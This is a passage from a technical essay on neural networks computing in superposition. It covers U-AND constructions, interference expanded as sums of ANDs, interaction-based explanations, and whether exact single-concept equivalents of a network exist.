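The bound also holds only for sparse inputs. In the table's network with 10,000 features and 600,000 neurons, each additional active feature adds an average of 0.045 to the reading of an AND that has one of its two features active. With 24 additional features active, the reading averages 1.08, while the clean circuit still outputs the correct value of 0. That average is higher than the reading for a true AND when only its two features are active.

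Another description of the same layer is exact on every input. Each neuron counts the active features in its subset and subtracts one, with a minimum of 0. Vaintrob and colleagues point out that this description can also be shorter than one that uses ANDs. In the network with 10,000 features, each neuron reads about 450 of them, so a complete list of the subsets has about 270 million entries. Describing the layer through its ANDs takes about 60 billion entries, because it requires listing the roughly 1,200 neurons shared by each of 50 million pairs of features.

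They prefer counting if the subsets form natural families or if later layers use the counts directly. Otherwise, they prefer ANDs. On this view, the right clean counterpart of a layer depends partly on the layers after it.

### Reading a clean circuit into an untrained layer

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights ε-linearly represents U-AND, so the subsets don't have to be designed. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, as they might be before training starts, and the biases are zero. The width again grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

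A simplified case shows why this works. Take two features x and y and four neurons whose weights are all 1 or −1, in every combination of signs:

| Neuron | Neither active | Only x | Only y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = ReLU(x + y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B = ReLU(x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C = ReLU(−x + y) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D = ReLU(−x − y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracting the others and halving the result gives (A + D − B − C)/2. This is 0 in the first three columns and 1 in the last, so it equals x AND y. A wide random layer has many neurons of each kind for every pair of features, so the same rule works for every pair at once. Small errors remain because the weights vary in size and the four kinds are not exactly equally common.

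The read-off must be scaled according to how many features are active. If a third feature is also active and its weights are 1 or −1 equally often, the reading for a pair that is present falls from 1 to ½. With normally distributed weights, it falls to about 0.72 with three active features and about 0.52 with five. The detailed version of the theorem therefore assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, which roughly means the same number of active features. To remove this assumption, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that even out the lengths. For a fixed number of active features, the result also covers inputs in superposition, and m can be any fixed power of d, so the width can fall below both m^(2/3) and √m.

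The theorem weakens the evidence that linear probes provide about what a network computes. A linear probe is a read-off vector fitted to a labelled property, and researchers often take its success as a sign that the network represents that property. Hänni and colleagues warn that a probe may detect concepts the network never uses. They suggest this could explain why Marks (2024) could probe language models for XORs of arbitrary features. They extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, a popular method for extracting lists of features from a model's activations.

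A random layer can support several clean circuits at once. In the table above, B + C equals x XOR y, since it is 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise. The same four activations match both a circuit of ANDs and a circuit of XORs without error. Nobody trained the layer to compute either, and nothing in it favours one over the other. If a later layer used only B + C, the XOR would affect the output and the AND would not. Close agreement between a clean circuit and a layer's readings is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that circuit.

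Exact agreement on the final output is a much stricter test, but it doesn't always leave only one possible circuit either. Suppose a network outputs the XOR of "French" and "legal text". One exact replacement sums two units, "French but not legal" and "legal but not French". Another uses the units "French", "legal text" and "French legal text", with output weights of 1, 1 and −2. Every unit in both replacements stands for something a person can name, and the two replacements give the same output on all four possible inputs.

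## What interference consists of, and the argument that it cannot be removed

Each error in a U-AND network's readings is a fixed function of which features are active, though the errors look like noise. Writing that function as a weighted sum of ANDs shows which units an exact equivalent would need.

### One shared neuron as a sum of ANDs

Let bᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise. For a neuron that helps read off the AND of features 1 and 2, Hänni and colleagues split the total before the ReLU into b₁ + b₂ − 1, which belongs to that pair, and an interference term for every other feature in the neuron's subset. After the ReLU, the split is less simple because the effect of another feature in the subset, feature 3, depends on features 1 and 2. If neither is active, switching on feature 3 raises the total from −1 to 0, and the output stays at 0. If at least one is active, switching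 on feature 3 raises the output by 1.

A neuron that sums its features and subtracts 1 outputs j − 1 when j of them are active, or 0 when none is. This output exactly equals the number of active pairs, minus the number of active triples, plus the number of active groups of four, and so on with alternating signs. With four active features, there are six pairs, four triples and one group of four, so the output is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. With five, it is 10 − 10 + 5 − 1 = 4.

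A group of features is active when the AND of its members is 1. The neuron's AND-expansion is therefore the sum of the ANDs of all its pairs, minus those of all its triples, plus those of all its groups of four, and so on. For a neuron that reads features 1, 2 and 3, it is

AND₁₂ + AND₁₃ + AND₂₃ − AND₁₂₃.

### A reading made from two neurons

Suppose a network reads off the AND of features 1 and 2 by averaging two neurons, one that reads features 1, 2 and 3, and the other that reads features 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the result for six input patterns.

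| Active features | Neuron {1, 2, 3} | Neuron {1, 2, 4} | Reading | True AND of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When features 1, 3 and 4 are active, the reading is a full false positive. It equals the reading for features 1 and 2 alone, so no later rule that sees only this reading can correct it. Averaging the two expansions gives the reading exactly:

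AND₁₂ + ½(AND₁₃ + AND₂₃ − AND₁₂₃) + ½(AND₁₄ + AND₂₄ − AND₁₂₄).

The first term is the correct answer and the rest is interference. The first bracket equals 1 when feature 3 is active together with feature 1, feature 2 or both, and the second equals 1 when feature 4 is active together with feature 1, feature 2 or both. The clean circuit needs one unit for this output, while an exact equivalent built from ANDs needs seven.

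With only two neurons, each bracket has a weight of ½. In the previous section's network with 10,000 features, few of the neurons used for a reading share any given third feature, and the weight of the bracket for that feature averages 0.045. That network's expansion has far more terms, but most are much smaller.

### How many units the expansion needs

The expansion is unique, so no other selection of ANDs would give a shorter sum. On the empty input every AND is 0, so the output is the constant. Inputs with one active feature then determine the weight of each feature. When only features 1 and 2 are active, the only weight still unknown is that of AND₁₂, and each larger set of active features determines one more weight in the same way. If at most s features can be active, ANDs of more than s features are always 0 and can be dropped, and the allowed inputs still determine all the remaining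 weights.

For a U-AND neuron that reads ten features, every AND of two or more of them has a weight of 1 or −1, so each must be included unless the sparsity limit excludes it.

| Most features active at once | AND units for one neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 165 |
| 4 | 375 |
| 10 | 1,013 |

When at most one feature is active, this neuron never fires. A neuron with other weights might fire, but it still splits exactly into units that each read one feature. If its bias is c and its weight on feature i is wᵢ, its output is ReLU(c) plus, when feature i is active, ReLU(wᵢ + c) − ReLU(c).

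When at most two features are active, only pairs appear, and the AND of every pair is a gate of U-AND. An exact equivalent can therefore use the same units as the clean circuit, but it connects them to the outputs differently. The clean circuit has one connection per output, while the reading in the two-neuron example is the sum of AND₁₂ with weight 1 and four other ANDs with weight ½ each. In the network with 10,000 features, the neurons behind a single reading respond to roughly 46 million of the 50 million possible pairs. The exact equivalent has units that each stand for one concept, and no more of them than the clean circuit has, but its connections are far too dense to meet the sparsity condition.

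When three or more features are active, the equivalent also needs units that match no gate of U-AND. Three features in that network share about 55 neurons on average, so practically every triple needs its own unit. This adds about 167 billion units to the 50 million that match gates.

### The argument in five premises

These counts suggest an argument that a network computing in superposition has no exact equivalent made of single-concept units:

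1. Features that can be active together share neurons.
2. A nonlinear function of a sum of features creates cross terms, meaning terms that depend on several features jointly.
3. These cross terms affect the network's output.
4. Some of them match no concept.
5. An exact equivalent has to reproduce their effect on the output.

If all five hold, some units of the exact equivalent represent no concept. Uniqueness strengthens the argument, because no combination of other ANDs can replace a missing one, but uniqueness applies only to sums of ANDs. If "feature 3 together with feature 1 or feature 2" can be a unit, and likewise for feature 4, the two-neuron reading needs three units instead of seven. So the argument depends on which units are allowed as well as on the arithmetic.

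### When a sum creates cross terms

For two boolean features with weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias c, the weight of the cross term is

ReLU(w₁ + w₂ + c) − ReLU(w₁ + c) − ReLU(w₂ + c) + ReLU(c).

The interaction between two features is the neuron's output when both are on, minus its outputs when each is on alone, plus its output when neither is on. With both weights 1 and a bias of −1, this is 1, and the neuron computes an AND. With weights 2 and −½ and no bias, as in the neuron from the absolute-value network, it is 1.5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. With weights 2 and ½ and no bias, it is 2.5 − 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. Here the total is never negative, so the ReLU never changes it and the neuron adds up its weighted inputs. Such a neuron can take a hundred unrelated features as input and still split exactly into a hundred single-feature units.

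The premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about nonlinear functions of sums. A shared ReLU neuron creates cross terms only if some admissible inputs put its total above zero and others put it below. But a network can't entirely avoid this if it computes anything beyond weighted sums of its features. AND₁₂ is itself a cross term, and the threshold that produces it in the two-neuron example also produces AND₁₃ and AND₂₃. A neuron that treats its three features alike can't produce one of these terms without the others.

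The nonlinear function determines how large the groups become. A neuron that squared its total would output (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)² = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + 2(AND₁₂ + AND₁₃ + AND₂₃), since b² = b when b is 0 or 1. Squaring never produces a triple, however many features are active. One layer of such neurons therefore has an exact equivalent with at most one unit per feature and one per pair, whatever the sparsity. Hänni and colleagues took the idea for their proof about random layers from this quadratic case. The 167 billion triples thus come from the ReLU's sharp corner, not from sharing alone.

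### Whether the cross terms match concepts

For U-AND with at most two active features, every cross term is one of the circuit's own gates, so the claim that some cross terms match no concept is false. But U-AND is unusual because it computes every pair of features. If a network computes only a chosen list of pairs, one neuron might help compute both the pair "French" and "legal text" and the pair "contains a date" and "mentions a bird". That neuron reads four features, which form six pairs, and the other four pairs are not on the list.

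In the version of this construction in Hänni and colleagues' appendix, connections have random signs. When two features are active, a neuron that reads both fires only if both connections are positive, which is true for about a quarter of the pairs it reads. Fewer unlisted pairs therefore create cross terms, but some still do.

When three or more features are active, whether the cross terms match existing gates depends on the circuit. An AND of three features matches no gate of U-AND, but it does match a gate in the network that Hänni and colleagues use to compute shallow circuits in one layer. For a circuit of depth 2, that network has separate groups of neurons for ANDs of two, three and four features. If at most four features are active, all its cross terms are therefore ANDs that it already computes, and only their weights are unwanted. For example, a neuron built for triples outputs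 2 when four of its features are active. Those features form four triples, each contributing 1, so the AND of all four must enter the neuron's expansion with a weight of −2.

As with the lookup table, adding concepts to the list can always make a stray unit count as a single-concept unit, and nobody has supplied a list for a trained network. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that there is no formal, universally accepted definition of the concepts a network encodes, and uses ANDs of input parts as a simplified definition. Under that definition every cross term is a concept, so the argument fails because of how concepts are defined, even though nothing new has been learned about the network.

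Some evidence suggests that interference in language models is not arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that polysemantic structure transfers across architectures and training regimes, and that the associations behind it are stable but not fully intelligible. This counts against the premise if a concept is something that different networks reliably learn, but in favour of it if a concept has to be something people understand. In the small model that Olah and colleagues trained from two random seeds, by contrast, the weights caused by interference did not agree between seeds. The two results are compatible, because real features are related in ways that synthetic ones are not, and those relations could influence which features share neurons. But a stable association between two features does not show that an AND of three or four features would recur.

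### Exact explanations of trained networks

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has applied the same expansion to trained networks. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) divide a single input into n parts, such as words in a sentence or regions of an image. Masking a part replaces it with a fixed baseline value, so each part acts as a boolean feature. They then expand the network's output as a sum over sets of unmasked parts, where each set is weighted by its Harsanyi interaction, a quantity from game theory.

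Suppose a network rates how positive a phrase is. It outputs 0 when "not" and "good" are both masked, −1 when only "not" is visible, 3 when only "good" is visible and −4 when both are visible. The interaction between the two words is −4 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −6. The words' separate effects, −1 and 3, and their interaction, −6, add up to the output of −4 when both are visible.

This works for any number of parts. On each of the 2ⁿ masked versions of the input, the output equals the sum of the interactions among the visible parts, plus the output when everything is masked. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) includes a short proof. In the sum of the interactions of all subsets of a visible set S, the output on each smaller set L within S appears repeatedly with alternating signs. These terms cancel because 1 − q + C(q,2) − C(q,3) + … = 0 for any q ≥ 1, where q is the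 number of parts in S but not in L, and C(q,k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Only the output on S remains.

The expansion exactly reproduces the network's outputs on those inputs, including its errors. But the proof doesn't use any property of neural networks, so it would also work for a table of random numbers. For a ten-word sentence, the expansion uses 1,024 numbers, including the constant, to reproduce 1,024 outputs, so it is as large as a lookup table. It covers only masked versions of that sentence, so each sentence needs its own expansion.

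To get by with fewer terms, Ren and colleagues make three assumptions:

- No interaction involves more than M parts, where M is less than n.
- On average, the output does not fall as more parts become visible.
- On average, the output with m′ visible parts is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the output with m, for any larger m and some fixed power p.

The last assumption limits how quickly the network's confidence drops when parts of the input are hidden. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) justifies it by noting that networks often have to classify partly hidden objects, and so learn to use local information.

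Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds how many interactions of each size exceed a threshold τ. The bound grows roughly as nᵖ, up to a correction in the exponent. It is inversely proportional to τ and to the share of the interactions left after positive and negative ones cancel. In three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The researchers tested these models on 1,000 sentences, with ten words selected from each. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions were at least 5% as strong as the largest one, while the theorem's bounds averaged 184 to 293. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences satisfied the assumption that average output does not fall.

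These counts are low, but they leave out the weak interactions, which are not zero, so dropping them gives an approximation. The bound can't be extended to an exact expansion, because it grows without limit as τ approaches 0.

A U-AND neuron also breaks two of the three assumptions. For boolean features, its output equals the number of active features minus their OR, which is 1 if at least one is active. With three active features, for example, the output is 3 − 1 = 2. A neuron that reads ten features therefore has interactions of every size from two to ten. It also outputs 0 for any single feature but 1 for any pair, which violates the limit on how fast the output may drop.

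Ren and colleagues list ORs of many parts as a case where their sparsity result fails, such as a network that recognizes sky from any one of several blue patches. They suggest treating the whole OR as a single concept, which makes sense for sky but not for a random subset of unrelated features.

Random noise in the output is another of their exceptions, and it resembles small, irregular interference. The interaction of k parts adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so independent errors in those outputs accumulate. If each output has a typical error of 0.01, the typical error in the interaction of ten parts is 0.01 × √1024, or 0.32. Ren and colleagues recommend removing small noise before computing the interactions. That is sensible for a readable explanation, but an exact equivalent would have to reproduce the errors, which can take many large terms.

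*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), a later paper from the group, adds OR terms and proves that ANDs and ORs together can match the output exactly on every masked version. The expansion is then no longer unique, but it can be much shorter. The neuron with ten features needs 1,013 ANDs, but if one OR is allowed, it needs only eleven terms: the ten features and the OR of all ten.

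Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, use this freedom to look for short expansions. They choose the weights with the smallest total size that match the network's output on every masked version to within 2% of the average change in output between the full and the fully masked input. Across image classifiers, language models and a network for 3D shapes, the average number of strong interactions ranged from 10 to 79, out of about 2,000 candidates in most of the models. A hundred interactions and a constant explained 99.7% of the variance in the outputs, which leaves a typical error of about 5% of the outputs' standard deviation.

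Zhang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the number of strong interactions is M/(ηε), where ε is the tolerance and η is the share of the interactions that survives cancellation. M is the smallest total interaction strength that fits the average outputs to within ε, after adding up the interactions of each size. Reducing ε to 0 makes this bound infinite, as lowering τ does in the earlier theorem. Zhang and colleagues write that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

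A single replacement network would also need one list of units for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested how much a shared list covers, using hand-labelled parts as input variables. For 50 photographs of faces with glasses, the 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the strong interactions in an average photograph. For 100 models of motorbikes, they covered 69%. These are narrow categories with nine parts each, so a list for everything a network can classify would have to be much longer. The group's results give either an exact expansion with as many terms as outputs or a short one that is accurate within a tolerance. Their only bound on the size of an exact expansion is the number of possible subsets.

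### Ways around the remaining premises

The remaining claims are that features active at the same time share neurons, that cross terms reach the output, and that an exact equivalent must reproduce those terms. The third is true by definition, so the only possible response is to argue that exactness is the wrong goal.

Features that share a neuron would not interfere if they never occurred together. Each neuron would then have at most one active feature at a time and would split exactly into single-feature units, even if the network had dozens of active features. The relevant measure of sparsity is therefore the number of active features per neuron, which can be much lower than the number per input. A network could keep this number low by using the same neurons for features that exclude each other, such as the possible languages of a short text.

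Establishing that a neuron is shared between features at all is also harder than it seems. Researchers often identify a neuron's features by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found coherent patterns in such inputs about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

A neuron can really respond to several features even when there is no shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues also discuss a study by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) of networks with enough room for every feature to have its own dimension. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features on the same neuron, and some kinds of regularization or noise kept them there. The argument still holds for such a neuron because it can create cross terms. But a clean network of the same size could perform the task, though its outputs would differ wherever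 the original's features interfere. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

Cross terms can also disappear before they reach the output. The neurons ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) and ReLU(1 − b₁ − b₂) both have AND₁₂ in their expansions with a weight of 1. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the ANDs cancel and b₁ + b₂ − 1 remains. A later layer may also not use a reading, or may apply thresholding, which sets values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1.

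Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) experimented on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found plateaus around its normal activations where small changes had very little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence that trained networks correct small errors. If the plateaus are even slightly sloped, though, the cross terms still reach the output, and an exact equivalent has to reproduce them.

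## Boolean features: exact equivalents on sparse inputs

When features are boolean, two ReLU neurons can produce a perfectly flat plateau, so small enough cross terms (interference between features) don't affect the output. Boolean features give the strongest case for an exact equivalent made of single-concept units.

### Removing small errors completely

The function that does this is

T(z) = 2ReLU(z − ¼) − 2ReLU(z − ¾).

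If z is at most 0.25, both terms are 0, so T(z) is exactly 0. If z is at least 0.75, the terms differ by 2 × ½ = 1, so T(z) is exactly 1. Between those values, T rises linearly from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network reads an AND by averaging 20 neurons, and other active features add 1 to four of them. The reading is 0.2 if the AND is false and 1.2 if it is true, and T corrects these to exactly 0 and 1. If the other features add 1 to six neurons instead, the reading for a false AND is 0.3 and T returns 0.1, so part of the error remains. If they add 1 to 15 neurons, the reading for a false AND is 0.75 and T returns 1, which is a false positive.

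Thresholding relies on the features being boolean. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) distinguishes recovering the features' values from identifying which features are active. When features outnumber neurons, a linear readout cannot recover all the values exactly, but a thresholded readout can identify the active features without error.

However, T uses two neurons per value it cleans. Applying it to the readings of all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features would take 9,900 neurons, twice as many as the clean circuit uses. A network that computes in superposition has to threshold its shared neurons instead, which works only if their correct values are 0 or 1.

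### Thresholding neurons that stay shared

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024, since revised and listed for ICLR 2026), Micah Adler and Nir Shavit construct a network that receives m boolean features, at most two of them active, and computes the ANDs of any chosen list of m′ pairs. Both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition.

Each input feature has a code, a random set of neurons whose size is proportional to log m. A compression matrix adds 1 to every neuron in the code of each active feature. A decompression matrix estimates each feature by averaging the neurons in its code. If an inactive feature has a code of 20 neurons and shares one of them with an active feature, the inactive feature's estimate is 0.05.

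The basic version of the network then works in four steps:

1. It decompresses the input into an estimate for each feature.
2. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and the network adds the estimates of the AND's two features to every neuron in that channel. The total is about 2 if both features are active and about 1 if only one is. Subtracting 1 and thresholding gives 1 or 0.
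3. It averages each channel to estimate the AND.
4. Each AND has a fresh code for the output. The network adds the AND's estimate to every neuron in this code and thresholds the result.

Steps 1 and 3 would produce m and m′ estimates, far more than the network's n neurons, but the network never has to hold these estimates. No ReLU separates the decompression in step 1 from the routing in step 2, so a single n × n matrix, computed in advance as the product of their two matrices, can perform both steps. The same applies to steps 3 and 4.

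With at most two active features, at most one AND on the list is true. The correct output is therefore 1 on the neurons in that AND's code and 0 elsewhere, or 0 everywhere if no AND is true, so thresholding can restore it exactly. Adler and Shavit's printed formula for step 2 subtracts 1 and then applies an ordinary ReLU, which would let a small positive error through when only one of the two features is active. Thresholding in step 2 as well prevents this.

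### How many neurons the construction needs

The width depends on how much interference reaches an output neuron in step 4. When an AND is true, about log m′ neurons in its channel are active. Each of them also belongs to about m′ log m′/n other channels, and raises the estimate of each of those ANDs by about 1/log m′. Each wrong estimate then reaches a given output neuron with probability of about log m′/n. Multiplying these four quantities gives an average error of about

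m′(log m′)²/n².

This stays small if n is a large enough multiple of √m′ · log m′. For a million ANDs, √m′ · log m′ is about 14,000, while a clean layer needs a million units. The paper does not calculate the multiple, so the formula shows how the width grows but not how wide a particular network must be.

Features that appear in many ANDs need different treatment, because they write to many channels. If two features each appear in t ANDs, they share roughly (t log m′)²/n neurons by accident. At the width above, this is about log m′ neurons when t = m′^(1/4), which is already as many as a whole channel contains. Adler and Shavit therefore call a feature light if it appears in at most m′^(1/4) ANDs, which is 31 for a list of a million, and heavy otherwise. They divide the list into three groups, with separate neurons for each:

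- **Two light features.** These ANDs use the output channels described above.
- **Two heavy features.** Each feature has one fixed random set of neurons, and the network reads an AND from the neurons that both sets share, as in the random-subset construction. There are at most 2m′^(3/4) heavy features, because each AND has only two inputs, so the network has room for larger sets.
- **One heavy and one light feature.** The network routes the light feature to neurons in the heavy feature's set. This fails for a feature in more than √m′ ANDs, because too many light features would crowd into its set. These "super heavy" features get input neurons that no other feature uses. If two of them are active, an extra neuron switches off the whole group, since the AND of two heavy features belongs to the second group.

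The codes are random, so an unlucky draw can produce too much interference. The builder can test the network on every pair of features, which takes about 50 million tests for 10,000 features, and draw new codes if any test fails. A network that passes contains no randomness and is correct on every admissible input.

### The clean layer that equals it

This network has an exact equivalent with one unit for each AND on the list. Each unit computes ReLU(bⱼ + bₖ − 1) from the values of its two features. A fixed compression matrix then writes the code of the true AND onto the output neurons. On every input with at most two active features, each output neuron has exactly the same value as in the compressed network.

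This equivalent meets all four conditions. It is exact, and each unit represents one AND that the circuit is supposed to compute. At most one AND unit is active on any input, and each unit has two incoming connections and roughly log m′ outgoing ones. There are m′ AND units. If the equivalent has to start from the compressed input, it also needs up to m thresholded units to recover the features. This adds at most 2m′ units, since each feature that matters appears in at least one of the m′ pairs.

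The exact equivalent of the U-AND network in the previous section also needed only pairwise ANDs, but a single reading could depend on 46 million of them. Here, the AND-expansion of an output neuron contains only the ANDs whose codes include that neuron. Features still share neurons, and the sums in step 2 still create cross terms, but these don't affect the output, so the argument against exact equivalents fails at its third premise.

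The equality covers the network's outputs but not its hidden neurons. The neurons in step 2 still respond when two unrelated features happen to write to the same place, and nothing in the clean layer corresponds to this.

### How wide the clean layer can be

A layer of n neurons can store exponentially many features. If it could also compute that many, the clean layer would be exponentially wider than the original. Adler and Shavit use a counting proof to show that the layer can't compute exponentially many features for chosen lists of ANDs.

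A network can output the ANDs of a fixed set of m′ pairs in m′! different orders, and each order defines a different function. A single architecture that can compute all of these functions needs different weights for each. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can recover the order by running the network on m′ test inputs, each with one of the pairs active, and seeing which output comes on. The weights therefore encode the order, so for almost all orders they must take up at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits.

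To convert the bound on bits into a bound on neurons, the proof assumes a fixed number of bits per weight and a fixed number of layers. The weights then hold a constant multiple of n² bits, which gives a lower bound of about √(m′ log m′) neurons. So n neurons can compute at most a constant multiple of n²/log n such features, which also bounds the width of the clean layer. For example, a single 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of 8-bit weights holds 800 million bits, enough for about 34 million ANDs. The clean layer could then be at most about 3,400 times as wide as the original.

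Without a limit on precision, one weight could encode the entire order in its digits, and the proof would not limit the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction meets the assumption, since its weights need only a constant number of bits on average. That average relies on a variable-length code, which the network has to decode before using the weights. With fixed-length numbers, each weight needs on the order of log log m′ bits, which grows extremely slowly.

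The bound also holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, for any fraction below one half. The proof then uses only orders that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of the tests. The recipient can still identify the right order because it matches the network's answers most closely, as in an error-correcting code.

Much of this bound comes from the order of the outputs, but the units of an exact equivalent can be in any order. If only the set of pairs matters, choosing a million of the 50 million possible pairs of 10,000 features takes about 7 million bits instead of 18.5 million. The bound stays near √(m′ log m) neurons when the list contains a very small fraction of all pairs. It weakens to about √m′ when the list contains a fixed fraction of them, so the clean layer could then have a multiple of n² units. If the list contains every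 pair, as in U-AND, only one set is possible, so counting sets gives no bound.

The proof therefore doesn't limit how many features a particular network computes. Shi and colleagues state the result for a network able to compute every task in a family, whereas a trained model computes only one function. Adler and Shavit suggest that the proof might extend to language models if training on differently shuffled versions of a text produced sufficiently different functions, but they don't try to show this. For an individual network that computes pairwise ANDs exactly, the only certain limit on the clean layer's size is the total number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. That is a fixed polynomial, so the fourth condition still holds.

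### More than two active features

The clean layer computes its ANDs correctly with any number of active features, but the compressed network does not. Adler and Shavit give an example with three active features, two of them super heavy and one light. The extra neuron switches off the third group of ANDs, so an AND of the light feature with one of the others returns 0 instead of 1. An equivalent that also matched this input would have to detect when at least two super heavy features are active, a condition that depends on how often features appear on the list and not on what they mean.

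A different, larger network can handle more active features. For three, Adler and Shavit make several pairs of copies of the network and assign each feature at random to one copy in each pair. The probability that two given active features are assigned to the same copy and the third to the other is ¼. With a number of copies proportional to log m, every pair in every possible group of three almost certainly shares a copy without the third feature at least once. Each copy computes the ANDs whose features it contains, but outputs 0 if it receives all three active features. The network adds up the copies' outputs and limits each total to 1.

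When up to v features are active, the probability of isolating a given pair falls to 1/2^(v−1), so the number of copies grows exponentially with v. The paper bounds the increase in width by a multiple of v · 2^v · log m.

| Most features active at once | v · 2^v |
|---|---|
| 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 160 |
| 10 | 10,240 |
| 20 | about 21 million |

If all constant factors are 1, then at v = 10 this formula gives fewer neurons than ANDs only when there are more than ten trillion ANDs. The exponential increase in size affects only the compressed network, since the clean layer still has m′ AND units. Several ANDs can now be true at once, so their codes may overlap, and thresholding reduces any total above 1 to 1. The equivalent must also cap its outputs at 1.

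The extension to more active inputs also matters for deeper networks. With only two active inputs, at most one AND is true, so a second layer of ANDs would always return 0. With more, the network can build an AND of many features as a tree of pairwise ANDs. Thresholding makes the result exact after every layer, so errors don't accumulate with depth. The exact equivalent of such a network is a stack of clean layers, one for each layer of ANDs.

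Removing the limit on active features is probably impossible with a single layer. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with pointing out that such a layer would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. The conjecture says that comparing every pair is close to the fastest way to decide whether a collection of vectors of zeros and ones contains two with no 1 in the same position. A layer that computed any list of m′ ANDs on all inputs would refute it even if the layer's width grew only slightly more slowly than m′/log m′. If the conjecture is true, single-layer networks with even this modest amount of superposition must make errors on some dense inputs for some lists, and the clean layer will not match them there.

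### Error correction with rare failures

Hänni and colleagues allow more active features with much less overhead, but their general guarantee has exceptions. Their error-correction layers use a staircase function in place of T. Each step is a copy of 3ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3ReLU(x − ⅔), shifted by a whole number. Four steps, built from eight ReLUs, round any value within ⅓ of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to that number.

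An error-correction layer reads all the features from the previous layer and writes each active one into a new random code. With d neurons and at most s active features, each code contains about √(d/s) neurons, and the feature adds 1 to some of them and −1 to others, so the correct total on every neuron is a whole number. Rounding restores this total exactly as long as it stays between −2 and 2 and interference shifts it by less than ⅓.

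For a fixed s, each neuron takes input from about m/√d features, as in the construction for ANDs of inputs in superposition. The same limit therefore applies, and the width grows as m^(2/3).

Hänni and colleagues state their result in terms of small reading errors, but a step in their proof gives an exact equality. Wherever the interference stays below ⅓, the rounded neurons are a fixed function of the true features, even if some totals exceed 2. The remaining reading errors, about √(s/d), come only from overlaps between the new codes. If the network ends with an error-correction layer, the clean circuit followed by the last layer's code and the same rounding reproduces the network's output exactly.

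| | Adler and Shavit | Hänni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width, without constants | √m′ · log m′ for two active features, multiplied by up to v · 2^v · log m for more | m^(2/3) · s², without logarithms |
| Depth | Unlimited | Any fixed power of m |
| Inputs covered | All with at most v active features at each layer | All but a negligible fraction of those with at most s active features at each layer |

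Ten active features multiply the width by 100 in the second column's formula, compared with 10,240 and a logarithm in the first.

"Negligible" here means that, for every power c, the probability of failure falls below 1/m^c once m is large enough. If s is fixed, there are fewer than m^s inputs with s active features, so the probabilities of failure on all of them add up to less than 1. Some choice of weights therefore works on every such input. The same argument works if s grows as a power of log m. But the theorem for deep circuits also lets s grow as a small power of m, and there are then too many inputs for the argument to cover.

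The guarantee holds for any input chosen before the random weights are drawn, even one chosen to break it. It does not cover inputs found by someone who knows the weights and searches for an exception.

Average error counts can be misleading about these failures. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study one layer of threshold units that computes boolean gates from random feature directions. They find that driving the expected number of errors to 0 can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. Gates that share inputs tend to fail together, so a rare bad case can produce many errors at once. For example, a layer that is correct on all but one input in a million, but gets ten million outputs wrong on that one, averages ten errors per input. Neither criterion guarantees that the layer is correct on every sparse input.

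## Real-valued features: what thresholding cannot restore

Many features come in degrees. A text can be slightly or very angry, and a network may need to pass that degree on to later layers instead of reducing it to yes or no. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, an exact equivalent has to match the original network at every value, including those at which a shared neuron is just switching on. The boolean result was exact because layers could round a slightly wrong value to the correct one, which they can't do with real-valued features.

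### Where a neuron bends the function

The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes an AND for boolean features. For real-valued features, it stays at 0 until their sum reaches 1, then rises linearly with the sum. Its graph is two flat sheets that meet in a crease along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

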